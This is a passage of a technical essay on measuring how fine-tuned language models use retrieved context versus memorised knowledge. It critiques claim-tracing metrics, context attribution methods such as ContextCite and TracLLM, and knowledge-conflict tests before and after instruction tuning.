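| All claims | 100% | 100% | 100 | 73.5 |

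The first two rows overlap.

CU rose by more than ten points, almost entirely because its denominator, the total number of claims, shrank. The number of context-supported claims stayed almost the same. More than half of the claims that disappeared had no support in any text, and most of the others were supported by the request.

These numbers are calculated from published aggregates, and they are exact only if the study's percentages come from pooling all claims in a condition rather than averaging a separate score for each answer. Pooling seems likely because the published SK equals PKP × PR to within rounding, which would not normally be true of averages of separate scores. However, Oestreich and colleagues report about 30–40% fewer triples overall, while this calculation gives 23–32% fewer across the five variants and four conditions. If the PA-RAG variant actually wrote 30–40% fewer claims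 with relevant context, the context supported only about 25–29 claims per 100 original claims. The number of supported claims would then have fallen, so the conclusion that it did not rise still holds.

The context backs 41% of the shorter answer instead of 31%, which is a real improvement for the reader. But the count gives no evidence that training made the model take more from its documents. At most, the model became more selective, since it dropped many unsupported claims while the number of supported claims stayed about the same. The measure that Ru and colleagues call context utilization avoids part of this problem, because its denominator does not depend on the length of the answer.

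The no-context variant shows that the share can be misleading. It never saw a document during fine-tuning, yet its CU with relevant context rose from 30.77% to 36.43%. But the number of context-supported claims per 100 original claims fell from 30.8 to about 26.5. None of the five variants produced more context-supported claims than the starting model.

Comparing the variants with one another is safer, because their answers have similar lengths. Across all test conditions, their answers contained between 0.97 and 1.07 claims per reference claim, so the variants had apparently learned to make about as many claims as the references. With relevant context, CU was about five points higher for the RAFT and PA-RAG variants than for the no-context variant, and length can't explain a gap that large. Training on contexts of varying relevance may explain it, although the "all" variant, which was also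 trained on such contexts, had nearly the same CU as the no-context variant, and each mixture had only one training run.

Answer length also affects comparisons with larger models. The study tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size, without fine-tuning it. Given relevant context, it wrote about 1.7 claims per reference claim. Its recall was 91.42%, far above that of any variant, but its precision was only 53.61%. Its F1 of 67.59% was lower than those of the PA-RAG and "all" variants and higher than those of the other three. A small model that writes answers of the expected length can therefore score a higher F1 than a larger one while covering much less of the reference.

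### Did the model learn more electronics?

Oestreich and colleagues take the rise in PKP as a sign that the models learned facts about their task. The counts make this less certain. Per 100 original claims, the PA-RAG variant made about 18 confirmed claims from outside the prompt, down from 22 before fine-tuning. PKP rose because the number of unconfirmed claims fell proportionally much more.

The pattern is the same without any context, when the model may have more chances to draw on memory. PKP rose from 54.07% to between 72.92% and 76.69%, while the number of confirmed claims from memory fell from 32.9 per 100 original claims to between 27 and 32, depending on the variant. The variants may still have gained knowledge of electronics, since that could also reduce false claims. But a model that had only learned to stop earlier and keep to the usual topics would produce similar numbers.

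The study tested knowledge separately, using the electrical-engineering questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. The table gives accuracy and standard error.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.79% ± 4.15 |
| No context | 68.97% ± 3.83 |
| Relevant only | 64.14% ± 4.00 |
| RAFT | 68.28% ± 3.88 |
| PA-RAG | 66.21% ± 3.94 |
| All | 67.59% ± 3.90 |
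| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 64.83% ± 3.98 |

The standard errors are large because this subject has only 145 questions, according to EvalScope's *MMLU* page, part of the documentation of a toolkit for testing models. That means the starting model answered 78 correctly and the variants between 93 and 100. The best and worst variants differ by only seven questions, too few to rank the training mixtures. The gain over the starting model is clearer, at least for the no-context variant. Its lead of 15 percentage points is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, treating the scores as independent. For the relevant-only variant, the ratio is about 1.8.

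All five variants improved, which is some evidence that they gained knowledge beyond the style of the references. However, the 72B model answered only one more question correctly than the weakest variant. This is odd, because one would expect a general model of that size to know more electrical engineering than a 7B model with a few hours of extra training. Perhaps the scores depend partly on how readily a model picks an option in the test's format, which fine-tuning can also change. The questions come without documents, so they cannot measure whether a model relies on supplied context or its own stored knowledge when it has both.

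### When more use of the context is a failure

Given irrelevant context, the relevant-only variant largely stopped describing the device the user asked for and instead described whatever the random chunks were about. Its CU was 38.79%, compared with 9.46% for the starting model, and its PR was about ten points lower. This would be the largest improvement in the study if a high CU meant good grounding, but reference precision and recall both fell to about 32%, and the share of claims supported by the user's request fell from 39.88% to 20.82%.

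The variant wrote about 28% fewer claims than the starting model, but shorter answers do not explain this rise, because the number of claims that the context supported also rose, from 9.5 to about 28 for every 100 claims the starting model wrote. There is also less doubt than usual about where these claims came from, since a model asked for a power supply is unlikely to recall the features of an unrelated product that happen to appear in three random chunks. The starting model's 9.46% is a rough estimate of the overlap that generic statements and occasional copying produce, and most of the excess probably came from the context.

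The likely cause is that every context in this variant's training belonged to the request, so using all of it was always right and the model never had to learn to check whether a passage was relevant. The three variants whose training included irrelevant context had a CU between 2.95% and 3.75% in the same test, lower than the starting model's. Among these, the PA-RAG variant drew 45.76% of its claims from the request and 51.84% from outside the prompt, compared with 40.56% and 56.52% for the RAFT variant.

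Earlier experiments point to the same cause. Zhang and colleagues found that training with only the document that contains the answer often gave worse results than training with distractors beside it. Bhushan and colleagues showed that a model can learn a different habit for each part of a book. They trained one Mistral model with irrelevant context for every question about chapters 1 to 3 and relevant context for every question about chapters 4 and 5, and compared it with a model trained on a mix of both kinds of context for all chapters. When retrieval failed at test time, the first model reproduced 68.1% of the words in the gold answers on chapters 4 and 5, compared with 75.0% for the mixed model. On chapters 1 to 3, the first model did about as well as the mixed model when retrieval failed, but scored 76.0% instead of 79.9% when retrieval succeeded. An average over the whole book would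 partly hide both differences.

A high CU is therefore good only if the context should be used. A test set can reveal a model that uses whatever context it is given only if some of that context is irrelevant, and adding irrelevant context takes almost no extra work beyond the additional answers.

Another way to look for such problems is to compare a model's scores with and without documents, as *ChipLingo* did for questions about chip-design tools. Correct documents raised the accuracy of the starting model, Qwen3-8B, by 7.3 points. After further pretraining on the domain, the same documents lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, from 48.2% to 42.7%. After additional training on questions with relevant, irrelevant and incomplete documents, the correct documents again raised accuracy, by 5.1 points.

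The paper attributes the loss to the model relying on its new knowledge and ignoring the documents. That would explain a gain near zero but not a loss, because a model that ignores its documents should score the same with or without them. Irrelevant documents also lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, almost as much as correct ones did, so it seems more likely that any added text disturbed the model after pretraining. The no-context variant in the electronics study shows a weaker version of this pattern, with F1 falling from 68.26% without context to 63.95% with relevant context. But noisy context did not lower its F1 (68.87%), so that drop may be specific to the answers in the sample.

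## Removing parts of the context and measuring the effect on the answer

Claim tracing compares texts, so it gives the same result whether a model read a fact or recalled it. Context attribution methods test the other half of faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the context. An experimenter deletes a passage and runs the model again. If the original answer becomes much less likely, the passage contributed to it. But deleting a passage can have almost no effect on the answer's likelihood for several reasons, including that fine-tuning has stored the same fact in the weights.

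### The drop in log-probability

The simplest method is leave-one-out scoring, which deletes one passage at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as

log p(answer | question, full context) − log p(answer | question, context without passage i)

The model processes the original answer token by token rather than writing a new one. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. A score computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

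Suppose a user asks for the maximum current of a regulator, and a passage retrieved from a datasheet gives it as 5 A. The model assigns the answer "5 A" a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.1 without it, so the passage scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.20 nats. The developers then fine-tune the model on the same datasheets. The probability is still 0.9 with the passage but is now 0.85 without it, so the score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.85 = 0.06 nats. The passage supports the answer as well as before, but its score has fallen by 97%.

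The new score correctly measures how much the model needs the passage, because the model can now answer without it. As with the "Paris" answer, the score does not show that the model stopped using the passage.

### Random removals and a linear model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many passages at once instead of one at a time. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
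2. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random subsets were enough for an accurate fit.

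On the log-odds scale, the regulator passage's removal score falls by a factor of about 10, from 4.39 to 0.46, while its log-probability drop shrinks by a factor of 38. Researchers who report how far removal scores fell after fine-tuning therefore need to name the scale.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues note as a limitation of their method that a source supporting a statement can score low if the model learned the fact in pre-training. One of their randomly chosen examples may show this. Given a Wikipedia article, Llama-3-8B answered that the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring sentence in the article received 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the top source sentence for a news summary. These scores are compatible with the model having learned Askin's party in pre-training, but also with the article mentioning the party so often that no single sentence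 matters.

### When several passages contain the same fact

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second explanation with two passages that both give the release date of a television series. Removing either one hardly changes the answer because the other remains, so both get low leave-one-out scores.

Other scoring methods handle repetition differently. A Shapley value, from game theory, is the average effect of adding a passage over all the orders in which the passages could be added. Single-text scoring gives the model only one passage. The table covers the case where any one copy of the fact is enough for the answer and the model has not memorized the fact. Each entry is one copy's share of the full effect, and ContextCite's weights are those before the LASSO penalty.

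| Passages that state the fact | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Shapley value | Single text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 3% | 17% | 100% |

With six copies, ContextCite measures an effect from adding one only when the random draw has deleted the other five, which happens with probability 1/32, or about 3%.

Wang and colleagues planted five passages that each led to the same wrong answer among the texts retrieved for questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Leave-one-out scoring found 24% of the planted passages, because removing one left four others that led to the same answer. Shapley values found 82%. Single-text scoring found 87%, but it misses passages that lead to the answer only in combination. Their own method, TracLLM, found 89%. It divides a long context into groups, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring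 ones and splits the rest until single passages remain. It runs this search with several scoring methods and keeps the highest score for each passage.

The model's memory acts like another copy of the fact, which deleting text cannot remove. Shapley values solve the problem of two identical passages by also testing contexts that contain neither. But in the regulator example after fine-tuning, the answer has a probability of 0.85 even with an empty context, so any method has only 0.06 nats to divide among the passages. Single-text scoring in its original form gives passages too much credit because it does not subtract the result for an empty context, so an irrelevant passage would score about 0.85.

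Some researchers think repeated information should score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a passage by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. But in their introductory example, where two people give the same directions to a café, the paper says the explanation should mainly credit the first person, while the formula would credit neither. A measure of unique contribution therefore cannot identify all the passages that support an answer, and the same is true when the duplicate is in the model's weights.

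*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that scores context tokens by similarity search instead of deleting passages and rerunning the language model. For each token of the answer, it uses vector representations to find the place in the context where the preceding text is most similar. If the next token there matches the answer's token, that context token gets credit. The resulting Shapley values are exact, but they describe this nearest-neighbour search. Xiao and colleagues tested the method mainly against labels of which passage contained an answer, and with Llama-3-8B it found the right passage for 92.5% of the marked answers in the QuoteSum dataset. This test is closer to measuring support than contribution, so there is no reason to expect TokenShapley's scores to fall when a model memorises a passage.

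### Shortcuts that can hide the effect of fine-tuning

Leave-one-out scoring needs one run of the model per passage, plus one with the full context. AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts that approximate these scores more than 300 times faster. One reuses computations for the text before the deleted passage, which saves about half the work. Another removes whole paragraphs first and then scores sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. A third computes the scores with a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, scores from a Llama model with 8 billion weights correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion version.

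This last shortcut is unsuitable for measuring the effect of fine-tuning unless the experimenter fine-tunes the small model too. Otherwise, the small model still lacks the new facts, and a passage that the large model no longer needs will keep its high score.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the leave-one-out score of every token without a substitute model. The number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the prompt. Their guarantee assumes that complex interactions among tokens have little effect on the output. So far they have tried the method on a model with one billion weights.

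### Fine-tuning on half of the passages

Trinh and colleagues directly tested how fine-tuning changes removal scores. They built a dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, from 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). That benchmark was made for research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from models. They fine-tuned on the benchmark's "retain" corpus and held out its "forget" corpus.

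Each question has six passages, three from each corpus. To choose them, the experimenters split the documents into 500-token pieces and searched for the ten pieces closest to the question and its correct answer. GPT-4o rated their relevance, and the top three from each corpus went into the context. GPT-4o then rewrote the shuffled passages as one coherent document, with markers showing where each part came from.

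The team fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with LoRA adapters of rank 16 for three epochs. To check that the models had learned something, they asked the questions without any context:

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 42.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 96.8% |

The paper gives no such figures for Qwen3-32B.

These gains are surprisingly large for training on a general corpus, especially one that should contain what a model may keep after unlearning. The paper is also inconsistent about the training data. It describes the data as the retain corpus, but its definition of one metric says that the questions and gold answers also come from the training data. If the models were trained on the questions, they could have memorised the answers without learning the passages. They would then not need any of the six passages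 to answer, including the three held-out ones.

### Four metrics

Trinh and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give a high score to a passage that helps the model answer correctly, even if the model also has the knowledge in its weights. They propose four metrics.

The base-model context attribution score (BCS) tests whether the k highest-scoring passages are sufficient and necessary for the starting model. Writing Acc for accuracy on the questions, it begins with the gain from the full context:

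Δ = Acc(all passages) − Acc(no passages)

Utility is the share of this gain that the top k passages achieve alone, and removal impact is the share that the model loses without them:

Util = [Acc(top k only) − Acc(no passages)] / Δ

RmI = [Acc(all passages) − Acc(all except top k)] / Δ

BCS = √(Util × RmI)

Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the six passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, a measure of similarity between rankings that gives most weight to the top places. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

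APS = 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC)

Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method assigns to the correct corpus. Trinh and colleagues calculate it only on questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the starting model does not. Since attribution methods produce scores instead of labels, the team added rules that label a relatively high score "context" and a low one "weights".

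The table shows the results, with three values for k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Model | Method | CAC | BCS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.48 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.16 / 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.37 / 0.20 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.33 / 0.42 / 0.39 |
| | TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | ContextCite | 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.41 / 0.43 |
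| | TokenShapley | 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.39 / 0.47 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.37 / 0.38 |
| | TracLLM | 0.34 | 0.62 / 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.46 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | ContextCite | 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.38 / 0.45 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.38 / 0.45 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.31 / 0.45 |
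| | TracLLM | 0.37 | 0.46 / 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.47 |

SSP was close to 0.5, the level of guessing, for every method and model. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B.

After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, much as expected from the regulator example, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly. Trinh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give unfaithful attributions when the context overlaps with the model's knowledge. Their practical concern is justified, since a system that discards low-scoring passages may throw away the evidence a reader needs to verify an answer. But a lower score is a failure only if it is meant to measure how well the passage supports the answer, because a measure of the passage's contribution should fall when the model needs the passage less.

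### How much agreement between rankings to expect

CAC has the same problem because it counts any change in the ranking as a fault. Fine-tuning covered three of the six passages, so a good causal measure should lower their scores relative to the other three, which changes the ranking.

It is possible to calculate what CAC would be for random rankings and for an ideal causal method. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) gives the definition. Let A(d) be the share of items that two rankings have in common among their top d. Then

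RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p A(2) + p² A(3) + …]

where p, the persistence, sets how quickly the weights decline. Trinh and colleagues used p = 0.5, so the first place alone has half of the total weight.

For two random rankings of six passages, the expected value of A(d) is d/6 up to the sixth place and 1 after that. The sum expected by chance is therefore 0.33, or 0.31 if it stops at the sixth place. The reported values of 0.36–0.43 for LLaMA3-8B are only slightly above chance, and the 0.34 for AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen3-8B is practically at chance. The appendix also compares rankings at p = 0.8, where chance is 0.61, so larger values there would not mean better agreement.

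Before fine-tuning, an ideal causal method would rank the six passages independently of their corpus. Afterwards, it would rank the three held-out passages above the three trained ones, keeping the original order within each group. The expected overlap between the two rankings is 0.54, so a method that responded perfectly to fine-tuning would score about the same as ContextCite did on Qwen3-32B, and far below the 1.0 that the metric treats as best.

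Most of the observed values are below 0.54, so most of the rankings changed more than this ideal case would explain. The passages probably repeat one another, since GPT-4o selected all six for relevance to the same question. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top passage produced 86% of the context's gain on its own, but removing it reduced the gain by only 25%, so the other passages must have supplied much of the same information. When passages overlap this much, leave-one-out scores are close to zero even before fine-tuning, and their order is largely accidental.

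The two rankings may also differ because the models gave different answers. The paper defines an attribution score for the response that a model itself generates. If the starting model chooses option B and the fine-tuned model chooses option C, the rankings are for different answers, and there is little reason to expect them to match.

Ties could push CAC in the other direction. ContextCite often scores several passages at exactly zero. If the software orders tied passages by their position in the document, the two rankings will agree for a reason unrelated to attribution. This might have contributed to ContextCite's 0.56 on Qwen3-32B, the highest value in the table.

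Trinh and colleagues did not include a control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so we can't tell how much of the change in rankings came from the knowledge in the passages and how much from fine-tuning in general.

### The size of the gain from context

Util and RmI both divide by Δ, which the paper does not report. If Δ is small, a few questions can change the results a lot.

For LLaMA3-8B, all 18 published values of Util and RmI for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of 1/8, allowing for rounding. All 24 values for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/43. This would happen if the full context had raised the number of correct answers by 8 for LLaMA3-8B and by 43 for Qwen3-8B, which are gains of only 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points on 1,987 questions. It would also happen if the team had used a sample of 100 questions or rounded accuracies to whole percentages, in which case the gains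 would be 8 and 43 points.

In both cases, Util and removal impact (RmI) for LLaMA3-8B move in steps of 0.125. With k = 1, TracLLM's RmI was 0.75 and ContextCite's was 0.38, a difference of three questions or three percentage points. Noise would also explain why, in the same row, removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of LLaMA3-8B's gain, but removing its top two eliminated only 38%.

TokenShapley's values for LLaMA3-8B, which include 0.06 and 0.19, do not fit the pattern. Δ depends only on the model and the questions, so it should be the same for all four methods. Trinh and colleagues apparently evaluated TokenShapley on different questions or in a different run, so its low BCS on this model may not be comparable with the other methods' scores.

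BCS also cannot measure how fine-tuning changes a model's sources, because Trinh and colleagues compute it only on the starting model. APS combines BCS with CAC, so it has the problems of both.

### Why no method could identify the trained passages

The chance-level SSP is less damaging than it looks, because removal methods could hardly pass this test. It includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context, so the model can do without all six passages, including the three it never trained on. Removal scores should then be low for every passage, and the differences between scores contain little information about the corpus.

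The labels record whether a passage's text was in the training data, not whether the model knows the fact in it. The model may have learned the fact in a held-out passage from another source, and it may not have retained every detail of a passage it was trained on.

The rules for converting scores to labels also discard the overall level of the scores, which is where fine-tuning had its clearest effect. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as "context" if it has at least one sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule divides each score by the highest one for that question, so the top passage always gets the label "context" if its score is positive, even if all six scores have fallen almost to zero.

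The scores did not distinguish the two groups at any threshold (the area under the ROC curve was about 0.5). This suggests that after fine-tuning, the trained passages scored no lower than the held-out ones. If the two groups also had similar scores before fine-tuning, their scores fell by similar amounts, as one would expect if the models had memorised the answers to the questions.

A method that labels every passage the same way can also get an SSP of 0.5, because each context has three passages of each kind. An earlier poster by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*, proposed separate scores for the two labels, which would reveal such a bias. Probes such as those of Brink and colleagues use the model's internal states instead.

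### Measures that rely on removal themselves

Trinh and colleagues also evaluated the four methods on five standard datasets, using two measures from the ContextCite paper. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sources.

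ContextCite had the highest LDS in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, with values from 0.77 to 0.97. AttriBoT's ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, TracLLM's from 0.62 to 0.82 and TokenShapley's from 0.11 to 0.58. The paper notes that these measures favour methods that resemble them. For example, ContextCite fits its scores to the effects of random removals, and LDS tests how well a method predicts those effects. A method can also do very well on both measures while giving a supporting passage a score of zero, because deleting a passage whose content the model already knows does not change the answer.

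One result for LLaMA3-8B on the TyDi QA dataset suggests a problem with the comparison. For k = 1, the drop was 64.2 for ContextCite and 38.9 for AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scoring. Exact leave-one-out scoring must have the largest drop for k = 1, since it selects the passage whose removal lowers the probability most. Either the approximation was poor or the two methods did not score the same responses and sources.

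### Finding the cause of a low score

When a passage scores low, we can also measure the probability of the answer with no context and with only that passage to help explain why.

| Answer without context | Answer with this passage alone | Likely reason for the low score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Likely | Another passage contains the same fact |
| Unlikely | Unlikely | The passage is irrelevant, or it helps only together with others |
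| Likely | Likely | Memory is enough, and the passage may be relevant or irrelevant |

The last row remains ambiguous if the experimenter has only the fine-tuned model. Scoring the passage with the starting model can resolve the ambiguity, provided the starting model lacks the fact. In the regulator example, the passage scored 2.20 nats before fine-tuning, so it is relevant, and the later score of 0.06 reflects what the model has learned since. An irrelevant passage would have scored near zero both times.

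For such a comparison, both models should score the same fixed answer, because otherwise a change in the score may come from a change in the answer. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so shorter answers, such as those of the fine-tuned electronics models, tend to have smaller total drops even if the model depends on the context just as much.

Some statements score low because the model can derive them from earlier parts of its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's year of birth and then his age. The context supports both, but the model can calculate the age from the year it has just written, so removing the source barely affects the second statement. This will often happen when a model reasons at length before answering. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write out intermediate steps, the removal scores of its final statements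 can fall even though all its reasoning started from the documents.

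## Tests in which the context contradicts what the model knows

Conflict tests make the context disagree with the model's stored knowledge, as in the "Tokyo" example, so the answer usually shows which one the model used. The hard parts are choosing facts the model knows and writing contradictions that resemble those likely to appear in use.

### Building the test

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set out a recipe that later studies adapted. They took questions with a passage that contained the answer and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, for example, now named Taiwan. They sorted each response into one of three classes: the original answer, the substitute, or something else. From the first two they calculated

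memorization ratio = n(original) / [n(original) + n(substitute)]

Longpre and colleagues used a weak test of what a model knows. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, but a model can do that by reading the answer there. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can therefore mean that the model never knew the original answer.

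Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, checked this more carefully. They asked each question without a document, discarded replies of "unknown", and had the model write out the background to its answer. They then gave the model that background as evidence and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, because the model's belief was not firm. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the share of answers that changed ranged from 2.3% for Llama2-70B to 16.6% for Vicuna-33B. They kept wrong answers, since those also come from the weights. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, instead required the model to hold the same position across several paraphrased prompts and to reject the alternative.

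Results can be badly distorted if a test doesn't first check that the model knows the facts being contradicted. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on ParaConflict, a dataset of 2,146 facts in six categories, such as capital cities and book authors. With no false statement in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 78% for a Ministral-3 model. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in the dataset. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, the prompt has not overridden anything the model knew.

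Classifying the responses is also difficult. Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 answers that their exact-match rule had put in the third class after ordinary substitutions. A fifth were variants of the original or the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and nearly half were made up and did not appear in the passage. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions that included the option "Uncertain", but this made the task less natural.

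Pandere and colleagues use a simpler measure, the contextual reliance rate:

CRR = n(context's answer) / n(all conflict prompts)

Experimenters can calculate CRR for a model before and after fine-tuning, or at several points during training. Unlike the memorization ratio, it falls when a model refuses to answer.

### The wording of the false context

Replacing a name in a passage can leave other details that point to the original answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the capital of the United States in which "London" replaces "Washington D.C." but the Washington Monument remains. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. Xie and colleagues suspected that this incoherence explained why models in earlier studies had so often answered from stored knowledge despite the context, so they had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting the false answers.

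The models answered from these passages far more often. Given two of them, eight models had memorization ratios between 1.7% and 15.8% on PopQA. When one passage supported the model's own answer and the other contradicted it, the ratios rose to between 43.0% and 65.4%.

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models answered from the context more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. Changes that add no evidence can matter as much. Repeating the false sentence once made every Pythia model favour the false capital on 85–97% of prompts.

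The phrasing of the question had the largest effect. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital when the prompt ended with a plain question and the letter "A:", but favoured it on 95.0% of prompts that ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. A CRR therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and an experiment that uses a single template may show only how fine-tuning changed the model's response to that template.

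### Three models before and after instruction tuning

Pandere and colleagues compared the raw and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on facts from ParaConflict. Their methods for studying the models' internals worked only with single-token answers, so they excluded all facts about book authors and company founders. This left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Between 61% and 70% of these prompts are about which sport an athlete plays.

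Each false fact came in two wordings. The terse version states the fact once and then begins the same sentence again. For example, the model reads that the footballer Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball, and then has to complete "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The coherent version is a short passage with made-up evidence for the false fact, such as Messi being drafted into the NBA. The raw and instruct versions of a model received identical text, without the formatting that chat models normally get. The experimenters let each model write up to ten tokens and searched them for either the false answer or the true one.

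| Model | Wording | CRR, raw | CRR, instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Terse | 0.675 | 0.263 | −0.412 |
| Llama | Coherent | 0.983 | 0.954 | −0.029 |
| Qwen | Terse | 0.645 | 0.220 | −0.425 |
| Qwen | Coherent | 1.000 | 0.878 | −0.122 |
| Gemma | Terse | 0.870 | 0.369 | −0.501 |
| Gemma | Coherent | 0.997 | 0.992 | −0.005 |

With the terse wording, CRR fell by 41 to 50 points, far more than chance could explain. The drop is surprising because instruction tuning is supposed to make models do what the prompt asks. Pandere and colleagues argue that rejecting an unsupported false claim is sensible. They conclude that instruction tuning gives some protection against one-line injections of false information but little against fluent misinformation, which the instruct models still readily adopt.

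Unlike the terse sentence, the coherent passages also repeat the false answer and end with an explicit question, followed by the start of an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that repetition and the form of the question can each shift results by tens of points, so either might account for much of the difference in results between the two wordings. A better control would repeat the terse sentence several times and end with the same question.

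Pandere and colleagues also don't describe testing whether each model could give the true answer without the false sentence. Facts that neither version knows would mostly raise both CRRs and make the measured change smaller. But if the instruct version recalls more facts in this sentence-completion format, part of the fall in CRR would come from better recall.

### Answers that follow neither source

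A fall in CRR does not have to mean a move to memory. With the terse wording, the number of Gemma's responses that contained neither answer rose from 0 to 48 of 870 after instruction tuning. Treating everything else as a memory answer gives this breakdown:

| Gemma, terse wording | Raw | Instruct | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context's answer (CRR) | 87.0% | 36.9% | −50.1 |
| Neither | 0.0% | 5.5% | +5.5 |
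| Memory's answer | 13.0% | 57.6% | +44.6 |

About a ninth of the fall in CRR is a rise in answers that match neither source, and the rest is a rise in answers from memory. The memorization ratio, which excludes answers that match neither source, rises from 13% to 61%.

Pandere and colleagues describe the 48 responses as abstentions, but their search would also put a response in that class if it named a third sport or used up its ten tokens on a preamble. They also compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers, which classifies every prompt as either context or memory. The resulting CRR was within 2.6 points of the original in every condition. If the context answer had been more likely on all 48 prompts, the gap for Gemma would have been about 5.5 points, so the model probably favored the answer from memory on more than half of them.

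A model shown a sentence that contradicts its answer may give neither its own answer nor the new one. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had DeepSeek V3 answer questions and then showed it a sentence contradicting each answer. The model switched to the new answer for 53.4% of the facts, gave neither answer in 25.5% of its responses, and kept its own answer in about 21%. Fine-tuning often makes a model more or less willing to refuse, so comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires all three shares.

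### The components that decide the conflict

Pandere and colleagues also asked what instruction tuning had changed inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing several attention heads. These small components bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, where it can influence the next word. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "context heads" and "memory heads" in the later layers and showed that switching some of them off can steer a model toward either the supplied context or its stored knowledge.

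Instruction tuning could have handed the decision to different heads, which Pandere and colleagues call rewiring, or kept the same heads and changed their influence, which they call gating. To find the important heads, they took the difference between the model's scores for the two answers just before it picks a word:

L = score(context's answer) − score(memory's answer)

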